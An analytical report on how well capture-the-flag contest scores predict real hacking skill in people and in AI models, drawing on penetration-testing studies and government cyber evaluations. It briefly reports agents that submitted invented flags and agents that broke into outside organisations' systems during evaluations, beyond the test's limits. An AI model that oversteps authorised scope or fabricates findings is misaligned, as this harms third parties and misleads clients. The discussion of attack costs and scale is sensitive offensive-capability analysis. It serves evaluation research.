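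Contests also leave out much of the judgement that AI-assisted work requires. Tsuji says that a model told only to find flaws produces many false reports, and that a model asked to sort them may dismiss the dangerous ones. A contest player can find out whether an answer is right by submitting the flag. A penetration tester's agent might report that a web page exposes private data when, as in an example from Include Security, the client meant the data to be public. The picoCTF players who let their agents submit invented flags could have let false findings into a client's report in the same way. An agent that scans systems without permission could cause more trouble at work than it did in the contest.

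### Bans, supervised finals and separate divisions

Some organisers have responded by banning AI. Ten teams competed in person for eight hours under a complete ban at the final of LakeCTF, run at the Swiss university EPFL. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* argues that a total ban is clearer than allowing only free models, because those models might improve. The organisers say they won't enforce the ban. A ban is easier to supervise when everyone is in one building, and Debono also suggests live rounds in which players share their screens. But players have to qualify first, and Kabir points out that if AI agents can solve the qualifying puzzles, fewer capable people will reach a final that still tests them.

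Bans on AI are much harder to enforce online. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4, 2026) is an organiser's account of disqualifying teams from BYUCTF, which prohibited AI. AI use was often hard to prove, and the most common cheating the organisers detected was registering a second team to get extra guesses. Technical barriers don't help much either, because players can get around blocked AI websites by using a mobile connection (cryptax, *CTFs and AI*, 2026).

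UMassCTF, the University of Massachusetts contest, created a separate division without autonomous AI. *“Old Fashioned” Division* (2026) explains that the division offers no prizes because they would tempt people to cheat. Employers could bring back that temptation by favouring candidates who did well in such divisions, since a job is worth more than most prizes.

Other organisers allow AI and try to make the competition fairer. Forkast describes plans for HalCTF, a contest for autonomous agents at DEF CON in August 2026, in which every entrant would use the same central model service. This would remove differences in computing budget, but the result would measure how well people build agents. Debono prefers puzzles with no fixed maximum score. He set one in which teams worked out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then wrote bots to beat the other teams. He thinks the ranking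 reflected their effort well, but he doesn't know how to design such puzzles for web security or cryptography.

### Asking players to show their judgement

An employer can learn more from talking to the player than from the score. For some puzzles, Kearns and colleagues plan to have picoCTF players explain their method and its limits. They also plan to hold more local contests, where people can see how others work. An interviewer could ask which model a candidate used, how much it cost and what it got wrong. Because a candidate could memorise an explanation written by AI, the interviewer should then ask what would happen if part of the puzzle changed.

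Hack The Box now sells a test of how well people supervise AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles*, the test assesses whether they notice errors in an agent's reasoning and know when to step in or leave it alone. Supervising an agent is closer to AI-assisted client work than finding a flag is, but the announcement gives no evidence that scores on the test predict job performance.

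For now, an employer could run two short, supervised exercises. Candidates would do the first without AI and the second with AI, all using the same model and spending limit. The second could include a convincing false finding and a system that the agent must not touch. Scoring the exercises separately would show whether a candidate understands the attack, can direct an agent, or both. The employer could later check which score better predicted how well its hires performed.

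## What the human evidence implies for AI scores

AI developers and governments use CTF puzzles to judge how dangerous a model could be, often when it acts without human direction. The evidence about people may help them interpret a model's scores, depending on why contest scores predict people's professional work.

Contest performance can predict job skill partly because contests and jobs sometimes contain the same task, such as turning a memory error into a working exploit. This applies to AI models as well as people, because it doesn't matter how the solver arrived at a working exploit.

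A score can also be evidence of traits that help with tasks the contest didn't test. People who solve hard puzzles are probably persistent and quick to learn, so an employer can expect them to pick up Active Directory or learn to avoid setting off alarms. This expectation is reasonable because different abilities tend to be correlated in people, so it extends to a model only if abilities are correlated in much the same way in models.

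### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face this problem whenever they give one group a test designed for another. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

*Measurement invariance* means that a test works the same way in both groups. Test-takers with equal ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition:

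F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the set of scores, ξ is the underlying ability, y is a particular level of it, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the scores. Researchers usually check for invariance with a simple model of each task:

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

Here α_i reflects how easy task i is, λ_i reflects how strongly success at it depends on ability, and ε_i covers everything else, including luck. The researchers estimate α and λ separately in each group. If the values differ between groups, equal scores may not mean equal ability.

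Suppose one puzzle is easy for people and another is hard, but the reverse is true for models. A person who solves the second puzzle can almost certainly solve the first, but a model that solves the second may not. An evaluator who wants to predict how a model would perform in an intrusion needs relative difficulty to be the same for people and models, both on the puzzles and on the tasks in the intrusion.

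No study seems to have run the formal check on hacking tasks. Hack The Box's records from NeuroGrid, where human-only and AI-assisted teams faced the same puzzles, could support a rough version. The clearest failures of this check so far come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't group into the five traits found in people. Hacking puzzles have right answers, so this is only a warning that a pattern found in people can be absent in models.

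Tests of ability look more promising. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

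But models' abilities may be correlated for a different reason. Ryan Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the common factor largely reflects model size, which has no equivalent in human populations. As a rough comparison, taller children between the ages of 4 and 16 know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age, but height barely predicts vocabulary among ten-year-olds.

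If a new model solves far more CTF puzzles than last year's models, it will probably also be better at getting through a network, because the changes that improved one skill are likely to have improved the other. A small difference in CTF scores between two leading models released in the same month is much weaker evidence that one is better at getting through a network. Specialised training could further weaken the link between CTF scores and other hacking skills. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared models from the same family and found that their CTF ability depended heavily on how developers had trained them after the initial stage, so training a model on CTF puzzles could raise its score more than its other hacking skills.

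There are also signs that people and models find different hacking tasks hard. Cybench rates its puzzles by how quickly people solved them in competition, but *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes that these ratings don't always match models' performance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, writes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten challenges. The models did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that required unusual discoveries or a long series of adjustments. Invariance therefore probably fails for hacking tasks, though nobody has measured how badly.

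### A five-stage intrusion

Suppose an attacker has to complete five stages to steal a company's data. An evaluator has tested a model on two of them, breaking into a server and gaining administrator rights, and the model succeeds 95% of the time at each. Nobody has tested the model on the other three, which are finding the server, moving through the network and copying the data out unnoticed.

The model's chance of completing both tested stages is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Its chance of completing the whole intrusion also depends on the untested stages. For simplicity, the table assumes that the model is equally likely to complete each untested stage once it has completed the earlier ones.

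| Success at each untested stage | Success at the whole intrusion |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2% |
| 60% | 19% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 66% |

If the evaluator knows only that the model's success rate on each untested stage is between 30% and 90%, its overall chance of success could be anywhere from about 2% to 66%. More puzzles of the same kind would hardly help, because even a perfect score on the tested stages would only shift the range to between 3% and 73%.

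For a person, the evaluator could start with a narrower range. If experience with human hackers suggested a 60% to 80% chance of success at each untested stage, the whole intrusion would succeed between 19% and 46% of the time. The contest score would mainly move the best guess up or down and would add little to that narrowing. With the GAMBiT correlation of 0.344, knowing people's scores leaves about 94% of the original spread in their performance.

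Much of the confidence in human competition scores rests on abilities so ordinary that nobody tests hackers for them. Anyone who can exploit a server can also click through a web page, remember what they did yesterday and notice that a login has failed, but an evaluator can't assume that a model can do these things.

### Flags that models get without hacking

A correct flag is also weaker evidence of skill when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 CTF challenges. AI judges traced each attempt step by step to determine whether the model had carried out an attack before the flag appeared. The share of flags that followed a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the four collections of challenges. In many of the other cases, the model came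 across the flag on the target.

Human reviewers checked the source of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning. They judged that the model had worked out 115 and remembered nine from its training. But a model that has read a walkthrough can also go straight to the right attack, and the trace would look genuine. Milner and colleagues cite another study in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The live challenges may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

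Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. It also changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings. With only six models, a few close scores could produce much of that change in ranking. A shortcut can also be relevant to how dangerous a model is, because a real intruder would use a password left in an open file.

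The number of attempts behind a score matters too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the CTF score as the chance that at least one of 12 attempts finds the flag. A model that solves a puzzle on 20% of attempts would score 93% on this measure. This is a fair estimate of what a patient attacker could achieve if the target confirms a success, as a CTF does. It is much less informative about a search for flaws in which the model has to recognise for itself which of its 12 answers is right.

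Tests can also become too easy to be informative about newer models, which is why OpenAI stopped reporting results on school-level CTFs. When most models score near the top, their scores vary too little to predict differences in skill. The same problem arises when employers hire only high scorers and then compare those hires' scores with their job performance.

### Two contests a week apart

An AI agent's rank in a contest that also includes people can be misleading. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two such contests that the research group Palisade joined in March 2025. At AI vs. Humans, 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one of the 20 puzzles. A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a general contest in which 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge.

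| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 (20th) | 20 of 62 (859th) |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 of 20 (21st) | 5 of 62 (2,496th) |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 of 20 (66th) | 2 of 62 (3,199th) |

The first contest had only cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles that an agent could solve on its own computer. About two-thirds of the puzzles in the second required players to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its software to do that. A human team that came 21st in the first contest would have known how to connect to a server, though it might well have found the second contest harder.

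The three agents finished in the same order both times, which would fit some general difference in skill, but with only three agents the orders would match by chance one time in six. Developers can also fix Palisade's problem. An agent's weakness may disappear with the next software update, so a poor result can go out of date much faster than a person's.

### AI agents and professionals on a live network

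*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest comparison between AI agents and working testers, carried out on a university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for flaws. They gave the same task to several AI agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns jobs to other models. Participants earned points for each flaw based on its severity and how hard it was to find and exploit.

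The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were valid. The other version used only GPT-5 and beat five of the professionals.

Lin and colleagues also give Cybench scores for some of the same setups, so it is possible to compare a few agents' results on CTF puzzles with their results on a real network:

| Setup | Cybench puzzles solved | Score on the live network |
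|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 in CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in CyAgent | 35% | 23.6 |

CyAgent is a simpler program than ARTEMIS for running a model. With GPT-5, it solved almost as many puzzles as ARTEMIS but scored little more than a third as much on the network, below every professional. Part of the reason is that CyAgent stopped on its own in under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for the full ten, and a short puzzle wouldn't expose that weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 solved fewer puzzles than GPT-5 in CyAgent but did slightly better on the network. Lin and colleagues tested each setup on the network only once, so that difference could easily be luck.

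People bring the same memory and habits to work that they use in contests, but a model's score depends on the software and budget it is given as well as on the model itself. Changing the software can change how well the model's CTF results carry over to professional work.

Two machines on the network show that people and agents can fail in different ways. On one, 80% of the professionals found how to take control through TinyPilot, a tool for operating a computer from a web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page, reported some lesser faults and moved on. The other was an old server whose web page would not open in modern browsers. The professionals gave up on it, although 60% of them had found the same flaw on a newer server. ARTEMIS got in from the command line by setting its tool to ignore the security warning.

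The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. Every player in a CTF starts with a large hint of this kind, because they know that each puzzle contains a flaw.

The study was more realistic than any CTF, but it left out defenders. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

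### AISI's simulated company network

AISI tests models on both CTF puzzles and a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the network task as a chain of 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering, that the model must complete to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain.

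AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model solved expert-level CTF tasks 73% of the time, and that no model had completed any before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

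The models' scores were less clearly separated on the CTF puzzles. UC Today reported that Mythos Preview solved over 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, a rate similar to those of Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models. An evaluator who looked only at those tasks would have missed most of Mythos Preview's advantage.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed Cooling Tower, a network with industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version couldn't do at all. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

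Two models with nearly equal scores on single tasks can have very different chances of completing an intrusion, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If the 32 steps were equally hard and a model had only one try at each, a model with a 95% chance of success at each step would finish about 19% of the time, while one with a 98.4% chance would finish about 60% of the time.

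GPT-5.5's results on several tests show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|
| AISI's six longest single tasks (over eight hours each for an expert) | Solved all six, one only with a larger budget |
| AISI's The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| AgentCyberRange, spreading through a network | Solved 31.7% of tasks |
| AgentCyberRange, attacking web applications | Solved 16.1% of tasks |

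In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a benchmark of the same name, made up of 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. The agents got only a web address or an entry point and had to find the flaws themselves. GPT-5.5 did better than the other systems tested. With more concrete hints, its success rate on web applications doubled to 33%, as one would expect from ARTEMIS's trouble knowing where to look. The rows in the table aren't strictly comparable because the two groups used different software and budgets, but near-perfect results on long single tasks clearly didn't guarantee success at a whole attack.

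Neither of AISI's networks tests stealth. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it is not penalised for setting off alerts. Some AgentCyberRange networks include defences, and Liu and colleagues report that agents fell for honeypots (decoy systems that expose intruders) and left warning signs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the NCSC's view in March 2026 that current models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But it also describes a July assessment of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and concludes that such models can now break into weakly defended company networks by themselves.

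No study seems to have calculated the correlation between CTF and range scores across a large sample of models. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) tests the same few models on both, but with six models, a correlation would have to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant. Several versions of one model also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, since they share most of their training.

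### Real organisations as targets

Some agents have also searched for flaws in real organisations' networks, which were not built as tests. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, reports that the security company Tenzai spent three months of 2026 competing on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, where the targets included networks belonging to government agencies, banks, airlines and other businesses. According to an AI-generated summary published with the article, Tenzai won using open-weight models from the Chinese start-up Z.ai.

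If so, this is better evidence of real-world skill than a CTF win, because nobody planted the flaws. But Tenzai's staff may deserve much of the credit, as the builders of an agent often do. One winner is also too little evidence to judge how well CTF scores predict success, since companies with equally good models may have entered and found little.

HackerOne's overall figures suggest that many people now find more flaws but also send in more invalid reports. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that submissions to bug bounty platforms have grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9 times. The valid share has therefore fallen by about a third, though she can't say how much of this is due to AI. Sprague thinks people are still better at finding flaws that depend on how a business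 works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. She calls the evidence suggestive, and her company benefits if human hackers remain valuable.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had unintentionally broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. These cases show that agents can get into real systems that nobody prepared for them, but not how often they would succeed against a typical company, because people hear about the break-ins and not about every failed attempt. They also show that an agent skilled enough to break in may not respect the limits of a test, a problem similar to Kolochenko's complaint about contest players who attacked systems outside the agreed scope.

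### What an attacker can do without

A high CTF score doesn't prove that a model can carry out a whole intrusion, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it. Although human champions sometimes make poor penetration testers, much of what they lack is useful only to a client. A criminal doesn't have to write a report, cover the whole scope or avoid damage, and may need only one way in. Two of ARTEMIS's 11 reports were wrong, which would waste a client's time, but an attacker would find that the method didn't work and try another.

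How much stealth matters depends on the attacker. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year needs a model that avoids detection, but a gang that plans to lock a company's files and demand a ransom within hours may not need one.

Low cost also makes an unreliable attacker more dangerous. At the bottom of the range in the five-stage example, an intrusion succeeds about 2.4% of the time. If a criminal sent agents against 100 similar companies and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 92%. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for a 16-hour run. At that price, all 100 attempts would cost about $29,000, while a human expert who spent 20 hours on each would need 2,000 hours. In practice the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and more copies won't help if they all fail at the same stage.

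A low score is also less reassuring for a model than for a person. Petrov and Volkov cite a test on which a model originally exploited 5% of simple memory flaws. Google's Project Zero raised the rate to 100% with straightforward changes to the software around the model. Sometimes a model scores low because it refuses the task. On the university network, Claude Code refused and found nothing, although ARTEMIS got results with the same underlying model.

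### Which claims need a direct test

Research on people is most useful to AI evaluators for identifying what hacking contests leave out. Evaluators can't use it to infer how a model would perform on those missing parts, because contest performance correlates only modestly with professional skill even among people, and there is little reason to expect the same correlations in models.

| Claim about a model | What a CTF score contributes | A direct test |
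|---|---|---|
| It can exploit flaws like those in the puzzles | Strong evidence, if the puzzles are new and the logs show an attack | More unpublished puzzles |
| It is better at hacking than much older models | Good evidence, unless the test is saturated | The same network for both models |
| It can find flaws in large, real programs | Some evidence | Current software, with the maintainers checking each report |
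| It can get through a company's network | Some evidence | Simulated networks it hasn't seen, with many attempts |
| It can avoid detection | Almost none | A network with active defenders, scored on alerts |
| It can tell when there is nothing to find | None | Systems with no known flaws, scored on false reports |

CTF puzzles could still be a cheap first check if researchers established how closely puzzle scores track scores on the more expensive tests. They would need to test many combinations of model and software on both new puzzles and defended networks, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores among models of about the same age and size. If the true correlation were 0.5, they would need about 29 unrelated combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
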